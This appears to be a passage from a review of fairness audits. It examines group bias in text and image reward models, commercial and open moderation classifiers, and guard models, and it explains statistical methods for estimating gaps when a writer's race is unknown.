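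The fixed-prompt and reasoning-problem results are therefore compatible. One model might behave in both ways, but nobody has shown this because the studies have no models in common. The distinction also affects Yang's conclusion that reward models reward dialect tokens in isolation and penalise dialect in context. The token test has less context than the reasoning problems, but it also puts the dialect in the answer instead of the prompt, and either difference could have reversed the result.

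Sorting the tests this way doesn't explain every result. The tests with human-written pairs and single tokens also change the answer but not the prompt, yet most models favoured AAE in both. Both tests use an unusual prompt or none, and both draw on the same collection of tweets. The fixed-prompt test uses realistic prompts but rule-made AAE. No test has yet combined ordinary prompts with answers written by AAE speakers, which Mire and colleagues recommend as future work. So far, the preference for SAE answers is well established only for rule-made AAE.

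### Answers that state a race or gender

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested a much more direct group signal than dialect. They put short statements such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." in front of answers and measured how the rankings changed. As in the other tests that change only the answer, the question stayed the same in every comparison.

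Their reward models work in an unusual way. Each one reads the question and both answers together, and scores the text twice, once with the answers in each order. Write $M(q, a_1, a_2) = 1$ if the model ranks answer $a_1$ above $a_2$ for question $q$, and 0 otherwise. The first measure, auto-influence, compares an answer with itself. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be two statements. The win rate of $p_1$ over $p_2$ on $n$ answers is

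$$w(p_1, p_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q,a} M(q,\; p_1 + a,\; p_2 + a)$$

and auto-influence is its distance from one half, $|w - 0.5|$. It is 0 when neither statement has an advantage and 0.5 when one always wins.

The second measure, cross-influence, uses a better answer $a_1$ and a worse answer $a_2$. Accuracy with the statements attached is

$$\text{acc}(p_1, p_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q,a_1,a_2} M(q,\; p_1 + a_1,\; p_2 + a_2)$$

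and cross-influence is the size of the change from the accuracy without any statements.

Even a slight preference can produce high auto-influence, because the two texts are identical apart from the statement. Cross-influence shows whether the preference is strong enough to outweigh a difference in answer quality.

In the main example, the team trained Llama 2 7B on comments from a Reddit forum for legal advice, using upvotes as a proxy for human preferences. The model's accuracy was 79% without any statements. The table shows the win rates and how many percentage points accuracy changed when the first statement was added to the better or the worse answer.

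| First statement | Second statement | First wins on identical answers | First on the better answer | First on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | None | 98.8% | +9.0 | −18.0 |
| Man | None | 93.0% | +1.6 | −3.7 |
| Woman | Man | 90.5% | +5.8 | −9.2 |
| Black | None | 99.4% | +8.0 | −15.2 |
| Black | White | 79.4% | +7.2 | −10.2 |
| Hispanic | White | 73.4% | +7.3 | −9.2 |
| Black | Hispanic | 81.9% | −1.7 | −1.9 |

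Both measures are needed because a model can prefer one statement fairly consistently but too weakly to affect many real comparisons, as in the last row. When the answers were otherwise identical, the model scored the one with "I am black." above the one with "I am hispanic." 82% of the time, but accuracy hardly changed whichever statement was on the better answer. By contrast, adding "I am a woman." to the worse answer lowered accuracy by 18 points when the better answer had no statement and by 9 points when it had "I am a man."

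Much of the effect comes from including any personal statement. Even "I am a man." scored higher than no statement 93% of the time. A personal opening may predict a comment's popularity on a forum where people share their own experience, although the study doesn't test this. Comparisons between two groups are therefore better evidence of group bias than comparisons with an empty prefix.

In the study, the average auto-influence for seven base models trained on the legal advice data was between 0.36 and 0.48 for gender and between 0.32 and 0.48 for race. These averages include comparisons with no statement, which exaggerates the role of the group. The average cross-influence was between 4 and 14 points for gender and between 2 and 13 points for race, but these averages also include cases where both answers had the same statement or neither had one. For Llama 2 7B, leaving those cases out raises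 the gender average from 5.3 to 7.9 points.

The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Kumar and colleagues also used comments from three more Reddit forums, on human resources, academia and simple explanations. Models trained on any of the four forums favoured "woman" over "man". They usually ranked Black first, then Hispanic, white and no statement, though this order was less consistent than the gender preference. On the human resources forum, attaching "I am a man." to the better answer and "I am a woman." to the worse one reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy to 47%, worse than guessing.

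The team also trained models on Anthropic's data, in which people compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. These models usually gave the highest scores to answers without an identity statement, which is sensible, since "I am a woman." is false when a chatbot says it. But they tended to score "white" above "Black", the reverse of the Reddit models. The effect was much weaker in models trained only on the harmlessness comparisons.

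To find out where the bias came from, Kumar and colleagues had the base models choose the better answer before any preference training. The models' preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large, for example, favoured "white" over "Hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on the Reddit data, all favoured "woman" and "Black", which is good evidence that the training produced most of the bias. The two Ai2 models in Yang's study, by contrast, had gaps with opposite signs, but those gaps came from changing the prompt.

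These results don't show how a reward model treats a user who mentions their race or gender, because that information would be in the prompt. They also may not apply to ordinary reward models, which score each answer separately. Kumar and colleagues use the statements, which they don't present as realistic text, to test whether a group label can change a score. In these models, it clearly can. The researchers also tested a remedy that involves retraining.

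### Reward models for images

Image reward models score a picture against the text prompt given to an image generator. A paired test of these models keeps the prompt fixed and changes the picture, rather than a text answer. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, April 2026) audited five models this way. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS learned from people's preferences between pictures. CLIP and VQAScore estimate how well a picture matches a text.

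The team used three collections of matched pictures. CausalFace has faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people in different occupations and settings. The prompts were mostly of the form "A photo of a … person", completed with an adjective such as "honest" or "poor", or they named an occupation. For each prompt, the researchers fitted the regression

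$$s \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender})$$

to the scores $s$. They first rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each model and collection, so that gaps are comparable between models. The last term allows the gender gap to differ between races. They also ranked the racial groups within each matched set, because a consistent order can matter even when the differences in score are small.

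HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of white people highest, even for prompts such as "a dishonest person". VQAScore ranked pictures of white people above those of Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last.

Differences in picture quality are less likely to explain the VQAScore result. If the pictures of white people were merely sharper or better lit, they should have scored higher for both "honest" and "dishonest". A reversal with the same pictures means that the model associates the groups with different words. Picture quality could partly explain the constant preference in HPS and ImageReward, because some of the matched pictures differ in details besides the person's race, such as earrings, facial hair or the background.

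Gender gaps were largest for prompts that named an occupation. The scores tended to favour pictures of the gender that makes up most of the occupation's US workforce. According to the supplement to *Bias at the End of the Score*, the prompts with the largest gender gaps included "nurse", "receptionist" and "handyman". Words that suggest submission, threat or sexuality, such as "meek", "thug" and "seductive", also produced large gaps.

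A picture of a male nurse matches the prompt "a photo of a nurse" as well as a picture of a female nurse does, so a correlation with real employment figures does not justify scoring them differently. A developer who generates several pictures and keeps the one with the highest score would end up with a smaller share of male nurses than the generator produced. Abdel Magid and colleagues also used the scores to alter pictures, which often changed the apparent race of the people in them.

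Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, gives a reason to be careful with artificial pictures. Xu changed the lightness of people's skin in small steps and kept the rest of the picture the same. The study used 54 artificial pictures and 210 real photographs to test four scorers: PickScore, ImageReward, a version of HPS, and LAION-Aesthetics, which rates how attractive a picture is without using a prompt.

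On the artificial pictures, LAION-Aesthetics clearly gave higher scores to darker skin. Choosing the highest-scoring of four pictures darkened the average skin tone by about one level on a six-level scale that dermatologists use. On the real photographs, LAION-Aesthetics gave higher scores to lighter skin, but the gap was about a sixth as large, and choosing the best of four did not significantly change the average skin tone. The HPS scorer also changed direction between the two sets, while PickScore's gap shrank but did not reverse. An audit using only the artificial pictures would have given the wrong direction for real photographs for two of the four scorers.

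On the real photographs, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore mostly penalised editing itself. They tended to score the original higher than versions in which Xu had made the skin lighter or darker. The same adjustment to the rest of the picture lowered the scores by a similar amount. A researcher who tested only lighter skin, or only darker skin, could therefore have mistaken a general penalty on edited pictures for a racial preference.

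Xu says that these results neither confirm nor refute the racial rankings that Abdel Magid and colleagues found. Lightening someone's skin by a few steps doesn't change their apparent race, which also depends on hair and facial features. Abdel Magid and colleagues had decided against using skin tone as a measure of race, partly because it is sensitive to lighting. But their matched sets are artificial too, and the rankings would be more convincing if they also held for real photographs.

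Attractiveness may explain part of the gaps. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports an experiment that altered individual facial features by different amounts and measured how the scores changed. The results suggest that reward models trained on human preferences favour attractive faces across different captions. The researchers caution that the editing software may simply produce better pictures for some features than for others. If the bias is real, attractiveness could act as a proxy feature whenever the people who rated the training data would find one group's pictures more attractive.

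## Audits of deployed services and naturally occurring text

An auditor can test a moderation service for score gaps without the company's help, using only the scores the service returns for submitted text. The auditor submits texts that people have already labelled harmful or harmless and compares the service's error rates for texts about different groups. Changing or hiding single words then gives some idea of what drives a score. This method can't show which training examples caused a gap.

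Most of the paired experiments used sentences that researchers or language models wrote for the test. Audits mostly use real comments and posts, so their results better reflect what users experience. The drawback is that comments about different groups differ in much more than the group they mention.

### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* audits Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API. Between March and August 2024, the research team sent these services more than five million queries in three experiments. The first compared error rates, the second swapped identity words, and the third measured the influence of individual words. The team ran the first two experiments twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results.

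The team used four datasets. Civil Comments is the collection that Borkan and colleagues built at Jigsaw, and HateXplain contains short posts, many openly hateful. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults. ToxiGen is partly machine-generated, and its hateful statements attack groups mostly without slurs. Each service returns scores for several categories, so the team chose the categories that best fitted each dataset and took the highest score. The table shows the percentage of harmless texts that each service flagged and then the percentage of hateful texts it missed.

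| Dataset | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 8 / 8 | 58 / 2 | 20 / 28 | 17 / 26 | 3 / 21 |
| HateXplain | 44 / 20 | 77 / 4 | 61 / 10 | 41 / 9 | 42 / 21 |
| SBIC | 13 / 25 | 50 / 22 | 32 / 42 | 9 / 53 | 22 / 55 |
| ToxiGen | 7 / 52 | 39 / 36 | 16 / 64 | 6 / 33 | 1 / 75 |

All five services missed far more hate when it was implicit. Perspective missed 21% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments and 75% of those in ToxiGen. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33% on ToxiGen is probably too low, because its reported accuracy of 70% would imply a miss rate of about 54% on a dataset that is half hateful.

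Perspective's AUC was 97% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but between 70% and 83% on the other three datasets. In *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier pilot that covered the other four services, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) found similar weaknesses and suspected that Amazon's model had trained on the Jigsaw data too. A service's results on familiar data may therefore be a poor predictor of how it handles a different site.

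The high false positive rates on HateXplain may arise partly because the services also flag insults and profanity, not only hate speech. The audit counts a flag on a crude but non-hateful post as a mistake, even though the service may be working as its provider intended.

The datasets also contain far more hate than an ordinary comment section. If 2% of a site's comments were hateful and Amazon's service made errors at the same rates as on Civil Comments, only about a fifth of the comments it flagged would be hateful.

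Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements. The team reports false positive rates as high as 99% for statements about Jewish and disabled people. It also reports that the rates stayed high under several configurations. This counts against one possible explanation, which is that Google's categories include "religion and belief" and "health", so taking the highest score across categories could flag harmless sentences about Judaism or disability.

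### Differences between target groups

To compare groups without choosing a cut-off, the team used pinned AUC. For each group, they mixed its texts with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset and calculated the AUC of the mixture. A low value means the service often ranks harmless texts as more harmful than harmful ones, but it doesn't show whether the errors are mainly false positives or misses. These are the results on Civil Comments, in percent.

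| Group mentioned | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 92 | 72 | 70 | 80 | 91 |
| Black people | 86 | 66 | 58 | 73 | 87 |
| Disabled people | 96 | 45 | 67 | 83 | 95 |
| Women | 95 | 61 | 73 | 79 | 94 |
| Jewish people | 91 | 58 | 67 | 77 | 93 |
| Latino people | 95 | 73 | 64 | 87 | 98 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 85 | 60 | 60 | 72 | 86 |
| Muslims | 89 | 57 | 63 | 74 | 89 |

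In every service except Google's, the two lowest values are for comments about LGBTQIA+ people and Black people. This doesn't fit the team's summary, which ranks moderation of texts about Black people as the second most accurate, after texts about women. The values for Latino and Asian people are less reliable because their samples had only 130 and 284 comments.

The order changes with the dataset. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's service did no better than guessing for statements about LGBTQIA+ people (49%), while OpenAI's scored 86% for the same group and lowest for women (82%). *Lost in Moderation* is also inconsistent about which groups are least protected. According to its abstract, services miss implicit hate especially when it targets LGBTQIA+ people, but in the detailed results the least protected groups are mostly disabled, Asian and Latino people.

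These figures can differ between groups because comments about some groups are harder to classify. The team used only texts on which at least three annotators agreed, which removes many of the hardest cases. This makes the labels more reliable, but every service probably scored better than it would on live comments.

Hartmann and colleagues reported in their review of Perspective that the tool scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the published documentation didn't mention. Civil Comments about the eight groups averaged roughly 60 to 75 words, so many of the longer ones must have exceeded the limit. Any abuse past that point in a comment would not have affected its score.

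### Which words drive the scores

In the second experiment, the team replaced 34 words for minority groups with majority counterparts, such as "gay" with "straight". This produced 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service and both sets of sentences. "Gay" raised it the most, by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Amazon's service had large gaps for Muslim and Jewish people on harmless sentences, and OpenAI's had the smallest gaps overall.

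Words for Latino people mostly scored lower than the words for white people that replaced them. This gap may come more from high scores for the word "white" than from leniency towards Latino people. Averaged over the five services, "Being White is fun" scored 0.33 and "Being Latinx is fun" 0.24, but "Being Male is fun" scored only 0.18. Some pairs also change more than one trait. For example, the team replaced "arabic" with "christian", which swaps a language or ethnicity for a religion.

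Google's service showed no large gap in scores between words for Muslims and words for Christians, although the team had expected one because the service produced many false positives. A category that gives similarly high scores to any mention of religion would explain both results.

For the third experiment, the team used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a result among the things that contributed to it. For example, a service might score a two-word text 0.8 with both words visible and 0.1 with both hidden. The score might be 0.6 with only the first word visible and 0.2 with only the second. Revealing the first word then adds 0.5 if the second is hidden and 0.6 if it is visible, so the first word's Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The second word's value is 0.15 by the same calculation, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.7.

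Longer texts have many more combinations of hidden words, so even an approximation takes many queries. The team analysed only the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain, which still took more than a million queries and, for Perspective and Microsoft, two weeks of continuous requests.

Identity words contributed heavily to the false positives. The top five words for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen included "gay", "chinese" and "muslim", and 26 of the top 50 words for Google's service named a group. In the hateful texts that services missed, words with pleasant associations, such as "lucky" and "brave", lowered the score. The team concludes that services rely too heavily on identity words. The word swaps support this for some groups, but the Shapley values are weaker evidence. ToxiGen's statements are about groups, so identity words are likely to appear in its false positives whatever caused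 the errors, and the team didn't analyse correctly classified texts for comparison.

### Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses from the same two datasets and sorted them by type. Their agreement was moderate, about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table shows the main types as percentages of each service's false positives.

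| Type of text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16 | 35 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Slur used without hate | 16 | 5 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| Counter-speech | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Dialect | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Hateful after all | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
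| Unsure | 10 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 11 |

Counter-speech is speech that opposes hate, often by quoting it. It made up 6 to 9% of the false positives in every service. These figures don't show how often a service flags counter-speech, because that also depends on what share of the harmless texts is counter-speech. If counter-speech makes up 8% of the false positives, the service flags it four times as often as the average harmless text when it makes up 2% of the harmless texts, but only at the average rate when it makes up 8% of them.

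The same problem affects the result for reclaimed slurs, which made up 10% of OpenAI's false positives and none of Perspective's. Perspective had flagged every sentence with certain reclaimed slurs in the HateCheck experiments, so its zero here is more likely due to the sample or the coding than to better treatment. The coders also had to guess who had written each text. Perspective had the largest share of slurs in the separate "used without hate" category, and some of those may have been reclaimed.

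Implicit hate made up 19 to 28% of the misses, depending on the service. Another 8 to 15% referred to the target group with an unusual term that the service seemed not to recognise. The coders thought that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful after all, so part of the measured error comes from the datasets' original labels.

### Flag rates without error rates

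Achara and Chhabra compared how often four services flagged comments about different groups, but didn't check whether the flags were right. They tested Perspective API and services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai on Jigsaw's comments. They also collected 1,147 comments from Reddit forums with a clear political leaning, and three graduate students labelled each comment as left- or right-leaning.

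All four services had their largest gap in flag rates for sexual orientation. OpenAI's gap was 0.132 for sexual orientation, 0.074 for gender, 0.051 for ethnicity and 0.033 for disability. Google's service was the fairest, with gaps close to those expected from flagging text at random.

Demographic parity can make an inaccurate service look fair. If a service has equal error rates for two groups with base rates $p_a$ and $p_b$, the gap in its flag rates is

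$$\text{gap} = (p_a - p_b)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

In Jigsaw's data, raters called comments about gay or lesbian people toxic more often than comments about heterosexual people, by about 0.06. On Civil Comments, *Lost in Moderation* found that Google's service caught 98% of hateful comments and flagged 58% of harmless ones. If those rates applied equally to both groups, the gap in how often the service flagged their comments would be 0.06 × (0.98 − 0.58) = 0.024. Perspective caught 79% and flagged 3%, which gives a gap of 0.06 × (0.79 − 0.03) = 0.046. Perspective made far fewer mistakes overall, but it would be about half as fair as Google's service when measured by demographic parity.

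The formula also suggests that base rates do not fully explain OpenAI's gap of 0.132. If the error rates from *Lost in Moderation* applied equally to both groups, the gap would be only 0.034, and even a perfect classifier would produce a gap of about 0.06. These estimates are rough because Achara and Chhabra's comparison group also includes bisexual people and other orientations. But OpenAI's gap is more than twice the larger estimate, and its service also had its lowest AUC on comments about LGBTQIA+ people, so unequal error rates are the most likely explanation.

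Conditional statistical parity doesn't help much. It compares only the comments rated as negative towards the people mentioned, which made up 67% of all the comments. These can include complaints and criticism as well as abuse, so the groups may still differ in how much of their text is harmful.

The choice of cut-off affects which service looks fairest. Achara and Chhabra counted a comment as unsafe if any category scored at least 0.5, and Google's 16 categories include topics with little connection to safety. Google's service may have looked fair partly because it flagged so many comments about every group. That would explain why its gaps grew when the cut-off was raised to 0.7, the minimum that Perspective's documentation recommends, while Perspective's gaps shrank. OpenAI's service returns its own yes-or-no flags, so it was never tested at the same cut-off as the others.

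Except in the Reddit data, this study groups comments by whom they target, not by who wrote them. Achara and Chhabra merged every group except the largest into a single minority category. For disability, they treated physical disability as the majority group, so the gap of 0.033 compares comments about physical disabilities with comments about other disabilities. It does not measure how the service treats disabled people compared with everyone else.

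Some gaps were larger in comments that mentioned two traits. In comments that mentioned both gender and ethnicity, OpenAI's ethnicity gap was 0.104, compared with 0.051 in the main comparison, while its gender gap was 0.035, compared with 0.074. The two sets of comments are different, and their base rates may differ too.

### Services that have changed since the audits

An audit's results can go out of date when a provider retrains its model. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of about 100,000 text openings that other researchers had scored with the same service by September 2020. By February 2023, the number of texts scoring above the 0.5 cut-off had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They didn't compare social groups, but a change this large could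 easily alter a gap measured at a fixed cut-off.

Some scores changed much faster. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in a benchmark that had been running for about six months. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 of the models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place without any change to its text.

Perspective API is about to close, and Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas in February. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After the API closes, researchers can still use these scores to compare groups within those datasets, but they won't be able to change a word in a text and score it again.

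Neither audit covers OpenAI's current moderation model, which dates from September 2024. *Lost in Moderation* ran its last queries a month earlier, and Achara and Chhabra tested text-moderation-007, an older text-only model. Microsoft now sells Azure AI Content Safety, not the Content Moderator that *Lost in Moderation* tested. At the time of those tests, Amazon and Microsoft published neither a version nor a date for the models behind their services, so an outsider would have to repeat the queries to find out whether those models have changed.

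### Harmless mentions of a group

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing models they can download and keep. Hu did this for six general-purpose language models and four guard models in Safety-Flag, the September 2026 benchmark. One part of the benchmark has 200 statements about social groups from ToxiGen, half of them harmless. Hu left out statements that human raters had scored 3 on a toxicity scale of 1 to 5, so the borderline cases are missing.

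| General-purpose model | Harmless statements flagged | Harmful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 72% |

Llama and Mistral both flagged a statement in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo almost never flagged harmless statements like this one, but it also did not flag a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. A developer who chose OLMo for its low false positive rate would leave the groups in these statements with little protection.

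Hu's comparison of general-purpose models with guard models combines ToxiGen with five other benchmarks, so it isn't specific to identity mentions. The general-purpose models flagged 33% of the harmless items on average and missed 18% of the harmful ones. The guard models all flagged fewer harmless items, but two of them missed many more harmful ones.

| Guard model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
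|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% |

WildGuard and Aegis had the best balance between the two errors, but each one's training data overlaps with one of the six benchmarks. Llama's extreme results also raise the average for the general-purpose models. GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu tested for reference, flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 19% of harmful ones across all seven benchmarks in Safety-Flag. The item sets differ slightly, and the guard models are also fairly old, but this suggests that a newer general-purpose model can match them.

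The instructions given to a model can affect its false positive rate as much as the choice of model does. Llama flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark made up of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and their unsafe counterparts. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the figure fell to 33%. Hu didn't repeat this test on the ToxiGen statements, so the false positive rates on those statements may also depend on the prompt.

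Hu also doesn't break the results down by group. Other researchers could, because every model's decision on every item is public, but the sample is small. If the 100 harmless statements were split evenly among only eight groups, each group would have about a dozen.

### Reward models and scientific abstracts

Song and colleagues did a similar audit using scientific abstracts from arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers. They found significant gaps between disciplines in all eight reward models. They compared disciplines instead of swapping words because, they argue, people from different groups ask different questions, and a swap test can't reproduce those differences.

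With 16,000 abstracts, even a small gap will be significant. The size of the effect is more informative, and it follows from the F-statistics that Song and colleagues report. The share of the variation in a model's scores that discipline accounts for is

$$\text{share} = \frac{7F}{7F + 15{,}992}$$

where 7 is the number of disciplines minus one, and 15,992 is the number of abstracts minus the number of disciplines. The table compares this share with their own measure, which divides the largest gap between two disciplines by the model's mean reward. The rank is each model's place on RewardBench, which measures accuracy.

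| Reward model | RewardBench rank | Largest gap divided by mean reward | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1 | 12% | 16% |
| ArmoRM | 2 | 10% | 3% |
| GRM | 8 | 82% | 6% |
| FsfairX | 12 | −112% | 9% |
| Eurus | 16 | 40% | 6% |
| Tulu 2.5 | 19 | 263% | 14% |
| RM-Mistral | 22 | 111% | 11% |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 23 | 87% | 18% |

The share of variation stays the same if a developer adds a constant to every reward or changes the scale. Dividing by the mean reward gives a figure that changes if the developer adds a constant, as the earlier example of adding 10 points to every reward showed. That figure is negative for FsfairX only because its mean reward is below zero.

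Excluding Nemotron, the more accurate reward models tend to have smaller shares of variation, which gives some support to Song and colleagues' conclusion that the best reward models are also the fairest.

Nemotron and ArmoRM, which have the smallest gaps relative to their mean reward, both learned to predict absolute ratings, while the other six models learned mainly from comparisons between answers. This difference could explain the two models' low percentages even if they are no fairer than the others. On a scale from 1 to 5, good abstracts have a mean well above zero, so dividing the gap by the mean gives a small percentage. Training on comparisons leaves the zero point arbitrary, so the mean can fall near zero and make the percentage very large. ArmoRM's averages are also close to zero, but its gaps are even smaller. Measured by share of variation, the two rating-based models are almost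 at opposite ends of the table, so rating-based training doesn't reliably produce small gaps between disciplines.

Five of the other seven models ranked the disciplines much as Nemotron did, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. Song and colleagues suggest that similar training data and methods may have given them a shared bias. Three of the five come from overlapping teams, which makes their agreement less surprising. Eurus showed nearly the reverse pattern, with a correlation of −0.74.

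The shared pattern could also come from the abstracts, which differ between disciplines in length, vocabulary and mathematical notation. A reward model that gives higher scores to long answers would score a discipline with short abstracts lower, regardless of who wrote them. A title also doesn't determine what a paper found, so a model given only the title may score an abstract full of specific results as if the results were invented.

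Disciplines therefore probably can't stand in for social groups here, even though men and women are unevenly spread across the sciences. Comparing abstracts by men and women within one discipline would test bias more directly, because the subject would stay roughly constant. The prompts also don't represent what different users would ask. Each one requests an abstract to fit a given title, but physicists and economists would mostly ask a chatbot for other things.

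## Measuring gaps when the writer's group is unknown

Most audits compare texts by the group they mention, because that information is in the text itself. The writer's group is harder to find out, and the standard collections of comments and posts rarely record it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) cites privacy regulations, data protection laws, and people's unwillingness to disclose demographic data as general reasons why researchers often lack it. A platform with pseudonymous accounts may never have had the information.

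When writers' race isn't recorded, an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier over-flags posts by Black writers needs a substitute for that information. Each substitute puts some writers in the wrong group, and these errors can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is.

### Substitutes for a record of the writer

The most direct method is to ask writers which group they belong to. Researchers generally check the other methods against these self-reports, but the people who agree to answer may write differently from those who don't. Some texts state the writer's group ("as a Black woman, I..."). These are a poor sample, because people mostly mention their race when race is the topic, and the classifier may react to the statement itself.

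Dialect estimators infer a writer's dialect from word choice. In 2016, Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor built the estimator used in most of the Twitter studies. They used tweet locations and census data to find words typical of neighbourhoods with many Black residents, and the estimator scores new tweets by those words. Because it measures dialect, using it to infer race will misclassify Black writers who use Standard American English (SAE) and other writers who use African American English (AAE). Sap, Card and colleagues found a smaller gap between self-reported racial groups than between estimated dialects, so the choice of measure affects the results.

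Lenders and health researchers mostly guess from names and addresses. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It takes the share $a_r$ of people with a given surname who belong to racial group $r$, multiplies it by the share $b_r$ of all the group's members who live in the person's area, and divides by the total of these products over all groups:

$$\text{probability of group } r = \frac{a_r\, b_r}{\sum_k a_k\, b_k}$$

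Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that an area is home to 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its white residents. The probability that someone with that surname in that area is Black is then 0.4 × 0.02 / (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.005), or 73%. BISG assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false when relatives live near each other. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, and critics questioned whether guesses about race could support such a penalty. The method is impractical for most moderation audits because they have usernames rather than surnames.

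The last substitute is to compare places instead of individuals. Dorn and colleagues did this in their November 2025 study of emotion classifiers, using 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014. They used each tweet's coordinates to assign it to a census tract and to one of 272 neighbourhoods. The more Black residents a neighbourhood had, the more often the classifiers detected anger in tweets from it (median correlation 0.27) and the less often they detected joy (−0.10). The correlation between detected anger and the share of white residents was −0.51.

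These correlations describe neighbourhoods rather than individual writers. The coordinates show where someone tweeted, which may not be where they live. Even in a mostly Black neighbourhood, the angriest-sounding tweets could come from other residents. Nobody labelled the 2.7 million tweets, so some of the pattern could also reflect real differences in what people wrote about.

Dorn and colleagues also gave each tweet a dialect score, which averages signs of AAE such as "be" for habitual actions. The score correlated at 0.68 with the share of Black residents in the neighbourhood, which suggests that it captures something real. But two of those signs are the n-word and compounds ending in "-ass", and the emotion classifiers reacted strongly to both. So when the team compared false detections of anger in tweets with high and low scores, it was partly sorting tweets by the words that triggered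 the classifiers. The comparison is a fair test of how a classifier treats that kind of text, but it probably overestimates the gap between Black and white writers.

### How wrong labels distort a gap

In the earlier example of a dialect marker, the classifier flagged 10% of harmless texts with the marker and 2% of those without it, which gave the two groups false positive rates of 6.8% and 2.4%, a true gap of 4.4 points. Assume that the groups are equally large. If the auditor puts a random 20% of each group in the other one, the measured rates are

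$$\text{FPR}_A = 0.8 \times 6.8 + 0.2 \times 2.4 = 5.9$$

$$\text{FPR}_B = 0.8 \times 2.4 + 0.2 \times 6.8 = 3.3$$

and the gap shrinks to 2.6 points. With equal groups and a share $e$ of random errors, the measured gap is always $(1 - 2e)$ times the true one, so an auditor who knows $e$ can correct for it.

Errors in inferring the writer's group shrink the measured gap more when one group is small. If group A wrote only 10% of the texts, the same 20% error rate would mean that most texts assigned to group A were written by group B, and the measured gap would shrink to 1.2 points.

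Now suppose the auditor guesses the group from the marker itself, assigning every text that has it to group A and every other text to group B. The measured rates are then 10% and 2%, a gap of 8 points, which is nearly double the true one. This guess is right for 77.5% of the texts, about the same accuracy as the guesses with random errors, which shrank the gap. An auditor therefore can't tell from the accuracy of a dialect estimator or a name-based method whether the measured gap is too large or too small. That depends on whether the method's errors are related to what triggers the classifier.

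Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in one dataset. They took 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had reported their race, and assigned each one the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and gender. They then guessed each voter's race from first name, surname and postcode. They guessed correctly for 81% of voters but misclassified 32% of Black voters as white.

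Premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters when race was self-reported. To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, the team replaced each premium with the average for the voter's true group and compared the guessed groups. The gap fell to $1.71. With the actual premiums, however, the gap between the guessed groups was $3.42. Both the premiums in this dataset and the guesses about race depend heavily on the postcode, so the postcode has the same role as the dialect marker. After controlling for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger by guessed race ($2.27) than by self-reported race ($1.74).

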